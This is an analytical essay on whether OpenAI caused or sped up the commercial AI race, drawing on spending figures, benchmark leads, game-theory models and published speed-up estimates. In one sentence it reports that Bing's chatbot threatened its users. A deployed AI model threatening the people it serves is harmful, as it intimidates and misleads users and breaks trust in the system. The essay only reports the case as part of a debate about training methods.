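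DeepSeek looks like the best candidate for a competitor that OpenAI did not create. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund that had assembled about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021, well before ChatGPT. He has described his aim as AGI itself rather than a quick profit. But he announced the move into AGI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT. DeepSeek's first general language model closely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA, and its best-known model, R1, uses an approach that OpenAI had shown to work four months earlier.

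That approach is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before it answers. They do this largely with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek published R1 and its training method in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though text from the web might have included some of those answers. Liang would probably have built language models without OpenAI, since he had the chips and the ambition, but perhaps later and with less idea of what would work.

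R1 also put pressure on OpenAI. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The company released o3-mini four days later.

### Where the money went

Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, is the best public measure of how seriously the largest companies took AI. These are approximate figures in billions of dollars, from the companies' own accounts and adjusted to calendar years:

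| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 131 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 |
| Total | 155 | 154 | 251 | 412 |

All four planned to spend considerably more in 2026. Surprisingly, their total spending did not rise in 2023. Amazon was building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, and Meta was cutting costs. Only Microsoft, which was building data centres for OpenAI, spent much more that year. The large increase came in 2024 and 2025, after companies had seen that people would use and pay for AI products.

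ChatGPT changed what companies bought but did not immediately raise total spending. On 24 May 2023 Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, about 50 percent more than analysts had expected, because cloud companies were ordering chips for generative AI. Its shares rose 24 percent the next day. Its market value grew from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion in 2024, according to Merchant.

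Investment in start-ups rose sooner. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times as much as in 2022, although private investment in AI as a whole fell. Microsoft's reported $10 billion for OpenAI probably accounts for a large part of the total. Investors had begun to back the field before ChatGPT was released. Stability AI, which made an image generator, and Jasper, which sold a writing tool, each raised more than $100 million in October 2022. Anthropic's early money came largely from people who worried about AI risk, including $500 million through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

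Merchant argues that the boom also owed much to its timing. Interest rates were rising, technology companies were laying people off, and cryptocurrency and the metaverse had disappointed, so investors and executives badly wanted a new kind of product. On this view, ChatGPT gave investors somewhere to put their money, and another impressive product might have done the same a year later. This plausibly explains why the reaction was so strong, but it also makes the choice of when to release ChatGPT more important, because the same chatbot might have attracted far less money in 2019.

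Share prices offer a cleaner test because they respond within days. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each listed American company's work generative AI could do or assist with. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed. Investors evidently learned something from ChatGPT that they had not learned from GPT-3, which specialists had been able to use for over two years. However, the study measures the value of using AI, so it cannot show that anyone built it faster.

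### How often the lead changed

GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months (Epoch AI). After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead changed 17 times by the summer of 2026, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

These figures count models, so they exaggerate how often one company overtook another. In a table that Epoch AI compiled at the end of 2025, new models took the lead 12 times, from Claude 3 Opus to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In five of those cases an OpenAI model replaced another OpenAI model, so the leading company changed seven times. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led, and OpenAI led for about 27 of the 32 months between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

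Some changes in the lead were also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 126.6 to 125.8, but the uncertainty in each score was more than ten points wide. Developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests, and Epoch revises old scores as new results come in, which can change the list of leaders (Epoch AI). A later version of the table puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the lead in June 2024, but the end-of-2025 version does not. Anthropic did not lead again until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point (ProPakistani).

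Even so, the leads clearly became shorter. GPT-4 had no public rival for most of 2023, but two years later OpenAI could not count on staying ahead for even three months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, they take fewer precautions as the lead shrinks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was already describing "toxic competition" in 2023, and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them.

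OpenAI also had to respond to this competition. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 154.0 on Epoch's index, against 150.3 for OpenAI's best model. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. Ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 152.0.

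OpenAI could not have trained such a model in ten days. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said it had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its release that week. But The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve it. The code red thus resembles Google's reaction in December 2022 more in how it affected priorities and release dates than in how it affected research. Google was now setting the schedule with Gemini, which it had built in response to OpenAI.

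### Whether progress itself sped up

The best score on Epoch's index rose by less than one point in the year after GPT-4 came out in 2023, compared with about seven in the year before, so these figures don't show ChatGPT raising the pace at once. That is partly because GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before it released ChatGPT, was unusually advanced for its time. Rivals spent the year catching up, so the earliest effect visible in these figures is more intense competition.

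The pace increased later. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the change starting around April 2024. It also cites a separate measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, on which progress sped up by 40 percent around October 2024. The delay of about 16 months after ChatGPT is roughly what one would expect if companies had to spend the new money on chips, data centres and staff before they could produce better models.

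But reasoning models explain the timing at least as well. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have improved by only 6, about as fast as the best score rose between March 2022 and May 2024 (Epoch AI). It seems that more money and more competitors kept the older method improving at its previous speed, and that the new method produced the acceleration. The comparison is rough, because developers moved their best people and much of their compute to reasoning models, and the older method might otherwise have improved faster.

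OpenAI also deserves some of the credit or blame for that, because it released the first reasoning model. But it was not far ahead of its competitors. Google had an experimental reasoning model by December 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach within four months of OpenAI's release. Researchers at several companies had been using reinforcement learning on language models for years, and DeepMind had built its early reputation on reinforcement learning.

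Better chips and training methods complicate the estimate further. Nvidia announced the H100, the chip behind most of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. It could train large language models several times as fast as its predecessor. DeepMind published its cheaper Chinchilla training method the same month. Both would have existed without ChatGPT, so even a smaller increase in spending would have bought much better models.

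Governments were acting at the same time. In August 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS Act, which offered about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. On 7 October, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions probably slowed Chinese developers, but they also gave the Chinese government a stronger reason to support its own chipmakers. Chinese companies started late on chatbots and have also had trouble buying the best chips, so the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret.

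## The argument that the race was inevitable

Musk told The Economist that all roads lead to acceleration. Altman had told him much the same in 2015, when he wrote that humanity would almost certainly go on to develop AI whatever anyone did. If they are right, OpenAI shaped how the race happened but did little to cause it. People who defend OpenAI this way can mean any of three things, some much stronger than others:

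- Somebody will build AGI eventually.
- A commercial race would have begun at about the same time without OpenAI.
- No single developer could have changed anything by holding back.

The claim that AGI will come eventually is the easiest to believe, but it does not establish the other two. If somebody is certain to build AGI by 2070, the race could still have begun in 2022 or in 2040, or one unhurried project might build it without a race. Even if a race was bound to start in 2022, a company that held back might have left everyone else a little more time for testing.

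Altman's 2015 email goes straight from the first claim to the question of who should build AGI, and never considers the second.

### What was already in place by 2022

The falling price of computing power is the best evidence that somebody would have built large language models. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the final training run for GPT-3, which cost roughly $12 million in 2020, would have cost about $3 million in 2025. In fact, Meta trained its copy of GPT-3 for less than that in 2022. Hundreds of companies would soon be able to afford an experiment that only a few would pay for in 2020.

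But we cannot predict from cheap computing when a company will spend billions of dollars. Baidu's researchers published evidence for scaling in 2017, but for more than two years no company acted on it by building a model close to GPT-3's size.

Some of the research behind ChatGPT also came from outside OpenAI. Google published the Transformer, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI on human preferences in 2017. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Google invented the key technologies behind modern AI and was then "caught entirely by surprise" when OpenAI turned them into a product. So Google could have built such a product, but having the technology had not led it to start a commercial race.

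Several developers had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022:

| Developer | Chatbot | Who could use it before ChatGPT | What it owed to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA | A limited number of testers | Little |
| DeepMind | Sparrow | Nobody in the general public | GPT-3 had strengthened support for DeepMind's language models |
| Anthropic | Claude | Nobody in the general public | Former OpenAI staff built it |
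| Meta | BlenderBot 3 | The American public, from August 2022 | It was based on Meta's copy of GPT-3 |
| Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters | The public, from September 2022 | Little; its founders came from Google |

Character.AI is the most telling evidence that a popular chatbot was close. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on Google's chatbots and left in 2021 after the company would not release one to the public. Google's caution was therefore already producing competitors without OpenAI's help, and investors would probably have backed more of them.

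But three of the five chatbots owed something important to OpenAI, so they are not independent evidence of what would have happened without it. If OpenAI had never existed, Claude's builders might have worked for several different employers, and Meta would have had no GPT-3 to copy.

The two chatbots that were open to the public also weaken the claim about timing. Meta released its chatbot in August and Character.AI followed in September, but no Google executive is known to have declared an emergency in response. Starting a race required a product good and popular enough to frighten the largest companies. Someone else would probably have made one before long, but OpenAI did so in 2022.

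### China before the GPT models

China's ambitions are better evidence that some kind of AI race would have happened without OpenAI. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game invented in China. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race.

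*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. They saw its work as an extension of what the American government could do, even though DeepMind was a private British company that its American owner had bought only two years before the match in Seoul.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The plan called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). OpenAI had not yet built the first GPT, so it cannot have been the reason for the plan.

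The plan covered much more than language models, however, including manufacturing, medicine, transport, cities and defence. Chinese companies in those years were best known for face and speech recognition, and Hao found that they began spending heavily on large models only after ChatGPT. So China would have competed with the United States in AI without OpenAI, but probably not at the same time over the same kind of system.

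China's reaction also began with a laboratory whose founders wanted to build AGI safely. DeepMind's success at Go in 2016 convinced a much larger competitor that it was behind, roughly as OpenAI's success with chatbots did in 2022. This makes OpenAI less unusual as a cause, but it does not show that laboratories have no influence on races.

### Claude's delay

The best evidence that developers had a choice is that Anthropic had a working Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose to delay its release.

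In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board. The paper discusses how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It proposes costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. A public promise to test models is one example, because breaking it damages the company's reputation.

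The paper used Claude as a case study. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that by waiting to release it until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it wanted no part in the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have caused. They classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost, which the sender keeps paying over time and cannot recover. They thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long public document about the model's risks, had been a less successful signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

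The paper's argument is weak on this point because a costly signal works only if other people can see what the sender gave up, and the public did not know in the summer of 2022 that Anthropic had anything to release. The delay could reassure people only after Anthropic told the story, and by then the story also helped it win customers and staff. Rivals who heard about Claude at the time may have taken it as a threat.

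It is uncertain whether OpenAI had heard about Claude. Amodei said on the podcast reported by NDTV that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" in 2022. He may have meant that these companies knew about Claude, or that they had similar models of their own. One critic of Anthropic suspected that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but thought this only about 30 percent likely. OpenAI already had GPT-3.5 and the methods for turning it into a chatbot, so a rumour is more likely to have hurried the launch than to have inspired the research. Reports that OpenAI's executives feared a rival's release are consistent with this.

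If those reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could both have waited longer had each trusted the other to wait. But Anthropic might still have released Claude a few months later, and its account of its motives comes from its own leaders.

### Altman's objection to the paper

According to Futurism, citing a New York Times report, Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over *Decoding Intentions* because it put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper, though she reportedly told the board she wished she had phrased some things better.

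The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a New Yorker account in which Altman then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, they found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. In May 2024 Toner publicly accused him of lying to other directors to push her out (Fortune, 2024). Altman called his own approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

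In the published parts of his email, Altman complains about the damage the paper could do but does not deny that ChatGPT affected other companies' safety. He may have denied it in private. The paper is weak evidence about Google because it was written without access to Google's records, and Google's own memos are much better evidence. But the quarrel matters to the claim that nobody could have held back, because it concerned a director who had praised a competitor for holding back.

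### What one developer's restraint is worth

By 2026 Anthropic was also arguing that one careful company can achieve little alone. That February it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led OpenAI's study of scaling laws, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

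The more developers there are, the less one developer's restraint raises the chance that all of them wait. Suppose that five developers each have a chatbot, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding it back for another year. The chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. If one firmly commits to waiting, the chance rises to 0.8^4, or 41 percent. With ten developers, the same commitment raises it only from 11 to 13 percent.

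One developer's restraint has some effect, but less with each new competitor. People who start a laboratory on the grounds that restraint is futile make that argument more accurate. In late 2022 Google, DeepMind and Anthropic, three of OpenAI's strongest competitors, were still holding back, so OpenAI's decision mattered more then than any one company's would now.

### "If we do not, someone worse will"

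This reasoning is sometimes sound. A careful laboratory can reduce the danger by entering a race that a careless one really is about to win, if the careful laboratory would win instead without making its rival more reckless.

Suppose a careless laboratory working alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a careful newcomer would have a 10 percent chance and would win the race half the time. If nothing else changes, the newcomer's entry reduces the overall risk to 15 percent. But if competition makes both cut corners, raising their risks to 30 and 15 percent, the overall risk is 22.5 percent and the newcomer should have stayed out.

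OpenAI's founders reasonably believed that Google was about to win. They paid less attention to whether they would replace Google or just compete alongside it, and they ended up competing alongside it. Each new company then gave the next one a reason to enter. Amodei and Musk, who came to distrust OpenAI, each started a company partly because they did not want to leave the field to the people already in it.

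Governments now use the same reasoning. On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported his remarks alongside those of AI researchers who thought companies could not safely slow down on their own and wanted governments to make everyone slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

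*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this situation as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, and the other will receive a smaller payoff B.

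Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Let A be 10 and B be 4. A country that accelerates alone always comes first, and two countries at the same pace have equal chances. If the winner has accelerated, both countries suffer a cost c from the extra danger. Two countries that hold back then get 7 each on average. A country that races against one holding back gets 10 − c. It gains by racing only if

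c < (A − B)/2 = 3

If its rival is already racing, it always does better to race too, because it will suffer the danger either way.

| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your payoff if c = 2 | Your payoff if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 7 | 7 |
| Race | Hold back | 8 | 5 |
| Hold back | Race | 2 | −1 |
| Race | Race | 5 | 2 |

When the extra danger takes 2 off the payoff, each country races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 5 instead of the 7 they would get if neither raced. When it takes off 5, a country races only if it expects its rival to race. If both expect restraint, they get 7 each, and neither would gain by racing alone. If both expect a race, both race and get 2 each. In their own model, Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries may still race when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, but that cooperation becomes more stable.

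The model assumes that somebody will develop AGI, but a race is not inevitable in it, because whether the countries race depends on the stakes and on what they believe about each other.

Bessent's remark could therefore help to bring about what he predicts. At around the same time, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, accused the United States of seeking to dominate AI. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying that China would never allow this, and that this "is why China is so committed to push forward AI leadership". Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, and officials on both sides have other reasons to want strong AI industries. But Patell and Guest also warn that foreign governments that fear American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

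Bessent's claim is also in some tension with accusations that American agencies made the same day. The agencies said Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. If Chinese developers rely on copying to that extent, their progress depends partly on American progress, and an American pause would slow them down as well. It would probably not stop China, which has capable researchers and its own chips.

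Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing to cooperate on a narrower question. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported the change in tone eight days after his warning. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The dialogue might protect the safety margin a little, but it does not show whether China would pause if the United States did.

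### Atomic bombs and human cloning

Altman's 2015 email proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". He was referring to how the work would be organised, but the original project is also the best-known case of people building a dangerous technology because someone worse might build it first. The United States began it largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. Stalin then greatly expanded the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen American designs.

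Physicists in several countries had understood since 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, so somebody would very likely have built one eventually. But the American decision to build one greatly affected when it arrived and how quickly the Soviet Union followed. Restraint also had some success. Patell and Guest point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

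The March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause made a more hopeful comparison. It said that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, yet there is still no confirmed cloning of a human baby. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and there was no rush to copy him.

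These cases show that "someone will do it" is not always true, and that one person's defection need not start a race. But nobody expected cloning to earn hundreds of billions of dollars or decide wars, and most people found it repugnant. Chatbots, by contrast, were useful and popular from their first week. Restraint over AI would therefore have needed much more than disapproval to hold.

### A history without the safety-minded laboratories

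David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, has imagined a world in which nobody worried about AGI. In his story the early writers on AI risk never influence the people who founded DeepMind or OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but they sell them as dull business software. The public notices them only in 2025, and for years few companies spend much on scaling.

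Manheim concludes that without these laboratories, progress would have been slower at first but more explosive later. In this scenario, companies initially see little reason to train their models on human preferences, and they treat accidents as ordinary faults to be patched. By 2027 they have realised that scaling works. Chips are now much better and more plentiful, so companies quickly build far more powerful models and use them inside their own businesses, although hardly anyone has studied how to control such systems.

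He says the story is not evidence, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate. It can show that it is consistent to accept that OpenAI sped up AI and still think the world would have been more dangerous without it. It also raises the possibility that a slower world might not have used the extra years to work on safety, because nobody would have been warning about AGI.

The sudden catch-up in Manheim's story depends on a large compute overhang. AI companies in his world had not been buying chips, so he has to explain why so many exist. He imagines that during the pandemic the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, licensed its technology to several other firms. Without that invented event, the chips would be scarcer and the ending less explosive.

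The world Manheim imagines is also much further from ours than a world without OpenAI. If only OpenAI were missing, Hassabis would still be running DeepMind, and Sutskever and Amodei might still be at Google. The writers who frightened Musk and Altman would still have been publishing. Some of the safety research that Manheim removes would therefore have survived, and so would DeepMind, which startled China in 2016.

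## Estimates of how much sooner AI arrived

OpenAI tried to estimate its own effect on the race before it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The GPT-4 system card describes this work and uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad practices, and bring powerful AI sooner.

OpenAI recruited people with a good record in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the GPT-4 release, such as a different date, less publicity or another way of selling access, would affect specific signs of acceleration. They expected that waiting six more months and running a quieter campaign than the one for GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI added, probably with ChatGPT in mind, that recent releases had taught it that keeping quiet has a limited effect when people can easily try something new.

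Waiting six more months would have put GPT-4's release in September 2023. OpenAI released it in March, saying it had already spent six months on safety work, partly because it was worried about acceleration. Paying ChatGPT customers could use GPT-4 the same day, Brockman demonstrated it in a live video, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on it for five weeks. But OpenAI kept the model's size and training method secret, citing competition and safety, so rivals had less to copy than they had with GPT-3.

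OpenAI did not publish the forecasters' numbers. Outsiders don't know how many people took part, which signs of acceleration they considered, or whether they expected a six-month delay to slow the field by a week or by half a year. OpenAI called its method experimental and gave no reason for going ahead despite the forecast. The system card is good evidence that OpenAI expected an earlier release to speed up the race, which matters for blame, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

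OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect other countries, and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products there. Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days after GPT-4's release, but it had been preparing since ChatGPT came out, so the timing is weak evidence of GPT-4's effect.

### Guesses about ChatGPT

The smallest published guess concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) in reply to safety researchers who thought that making models more useful had sped up AI development.

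In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He thought other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

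Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka defended the figure as follows:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
- It could vary by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
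- About half of that variation depended on which products succeeded, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that to be worth $10 billion, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

Habryka had chosen the $10 billion before he did this calculation, so the calculation is only a check that the figure was not absurd. Christiano accepted that 2 to 5 percent more investment was possible, and thought it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to go towards AGI as other AI spending, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

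Both men were writing in early 2023, before the spending boom. Another commenter estimated that the large technology companies would invest only about $50 billion in AI that year. This looks more accurate than Habryka's total, because the four largest spenders put $154 billion into all buildings and equipment in 2023, including Amazon's warehouses. With a base of $50 billion, an extra $10 billion is a 20 percent increase. At Christiano's rate of conversion, that would bring AGI forward by about two months, though he would expect diminishing returns to reduce that.

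Christiano also objected that people were crediting so many events with a large share of the boom that the shares added up to far more than 100 percent. This is a fair warning, but counterfactual effects can add up to more than that. If two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. Likewise, OpenAI's bet on GPT-3 and Google's decision to compete may both have been necessary for the present race.

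They also disagreed about whether RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good examples of conversation would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT impressed people because it was free, easy to use, and much better than they had realised AI was. He thought the public would have discovered how good AI was by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Habryka pointed to Bing's chatbot, which had threatened its users and which, according to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Others blamed the chatbot's behaviour on Microsoft's poor training data. The disagreement was mostly about how much credit RLHF deserved, and Christiano said it was reasonable to call the ChatGPT release itself "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

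### Anthropic, and guesses in years

In mid-2023 a critic of Anthropic guessed on LessWrong that the company's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months. His main reason was that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. He expected the effect to grow, because an earlier release brings in investors and researchers sooner, and AI then speeds up AI research.

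The writer the critic was arguing with thought the critic had confused a product's release date with the date of AGI. If ChatGPT had come out three months later, the well-funded laboratories would have kept doing research in the meantime, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. All the steps the critic listed would have happened before AGI anyway. Moving all of them forward by three months would bring AGI forward by three months, and moving only some of them would bring it forward by less.

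I think a product released some months early normally brings AGI forward by at most that many months. The exception is a product that changes how much people invest for years afterwards, as ChatGPT may have done.

The largest guesses concern OpenAI as a whole. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter estimated that without OpenAI's bets on scaling and RLHF, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later. He called this "eyeballing" and asked for better-informed numbers. Rethink Priorities, which had studied the GPT-3 period in detail, thought another developer would have made the same discoveries within a year and a half at most. Character.AI and Meta also had public chatbots before ChatGPT, though Meta's depended on its copy of GPT-3. Even a three-year delay is therefore hard to believe.

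Other commenters estimated the combined effect of the people who worried early about AI and then helped to found or inspire DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One thought they had sped AI up by about five years. Another thought it was less than four, even if they had given the field a ten-year head start, because video games would have paid for better chips anyway and a field that started later would have caught up quickly.

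| Who guessed | When | What would have been different | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 or later | He had not worked on RLHF and early language models | A few days, for powerful AI |
| Christiano | Early 2023 | OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks, for AGI |
| Habryka | Early 2023 | OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks, for AGI |
| Critic of Anthropic | Mid-2023 | Anthropic had not existed | 3–5 months, for powerful AI |
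| Rethink Priorities | 2022 | OpenAI had not published its papers | Months to 1.5 years, for the same discoveries |
| LessWrong commenter | 2023 | OpenAI had not bet on scaling and RLHF | 3–7 years, for something like ChatGPT |
| LessWrong commenters | 2023 | Nobody worried about AI had helped to start a laboratory | Under 4 years, or about 5, for AGI |

The estimates vary in large part because they measure different things. Removing one man's research from history changes the timeline less than removing a company, and a chatbot can arrive years early without AGI also arriving years early. Only Rethink Priorities based its figure on systematic research.

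### Why an earlier forecast is not an earlier arrival

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander used forecasts to argue that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time left to prepare for superintelligence. He wrote that forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had moved their estimate of its arrival from around 2043 to 2031 over the previous year. Safety researchers would then have eight years to prepare instead of twenty. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

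Later forecasts support his suspicion. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus forecast that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, and a weaker kind of general AI in August 2028. After more than three years of fast progress, forecasters expected general AI slightly later than they had expected superintelligence in early 2023, though the comparison is rough because the definitions differ from those Alexander cited.

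Forecasts can also move earlier when AI progress has not sped up. Suppose that AGI was always going to arrive in 2035, but forecasters expected it in 2043 because they had not noticed how good language models were. After using ChatGPT, they change their forecast to 2034. Their forecast is now nine years earlier, although AGI's arrival date has not changed. Christiano thought that such a gap between AI's real and perceived abilities explained much of ChatGPT's impact. Even if AI progress did accelerate, OpenAI would not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

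Forecasters in OpenAI's GPT-4 study answered a better question, because they compared two possible release dates for the same model. The difference between their two answers would directly estimate the speed-up, so the missing numbers matter.

### Trading total time for warning time

An early language model takes time away from people preparing for AGI, but it can also give them something real to study. Suppose that OpenAI brought language models forward by *a* years and AGI by *b* years. Then:

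total time lost before AGI = b

extra time between language models and AGI = a − b

Here are some invented examples, in which the world without OpenAI gets a ChatGPT-like model in 2025 and AGI in 2035:

| What sets the date of AGI | a | b | Language models | AGI | Years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No OpenAI) | – | – | 2025 | 2035 | 10 |
| Mostly compute | 3 | 0.5 | 2022 | Mid-2034 | 12.5 |
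| Mostly ideas | 3 | 3 | 2022 | 2032 | 10 |
| Money that language models attract | 3 | 4 | 2022 | 2031 | 9 |

If the date of AGI depends on compute, AGI has to wait for enough cheap chips, and an early language model mostly gives the world more warning. If the date depends on ideas, each discovery leads to the next, so making one three years early makes all the later ones three years early too. AGI then arrives three years sooner, and the world gets no extra warning. If language models also attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the world can end up with less warning.

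Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how useful the warning years are. Let a year with real systems to study be worth *v* times as much as a year without them. OpenAI's speed-up helps preparation only if

v × (a − b) > a

In the compute example, v has to be more than 3/2.5, or 1.2. If half of the three-year speed-up carries through to AGI, v has to be more than 2. In the ideas example, no value of v is high enough.

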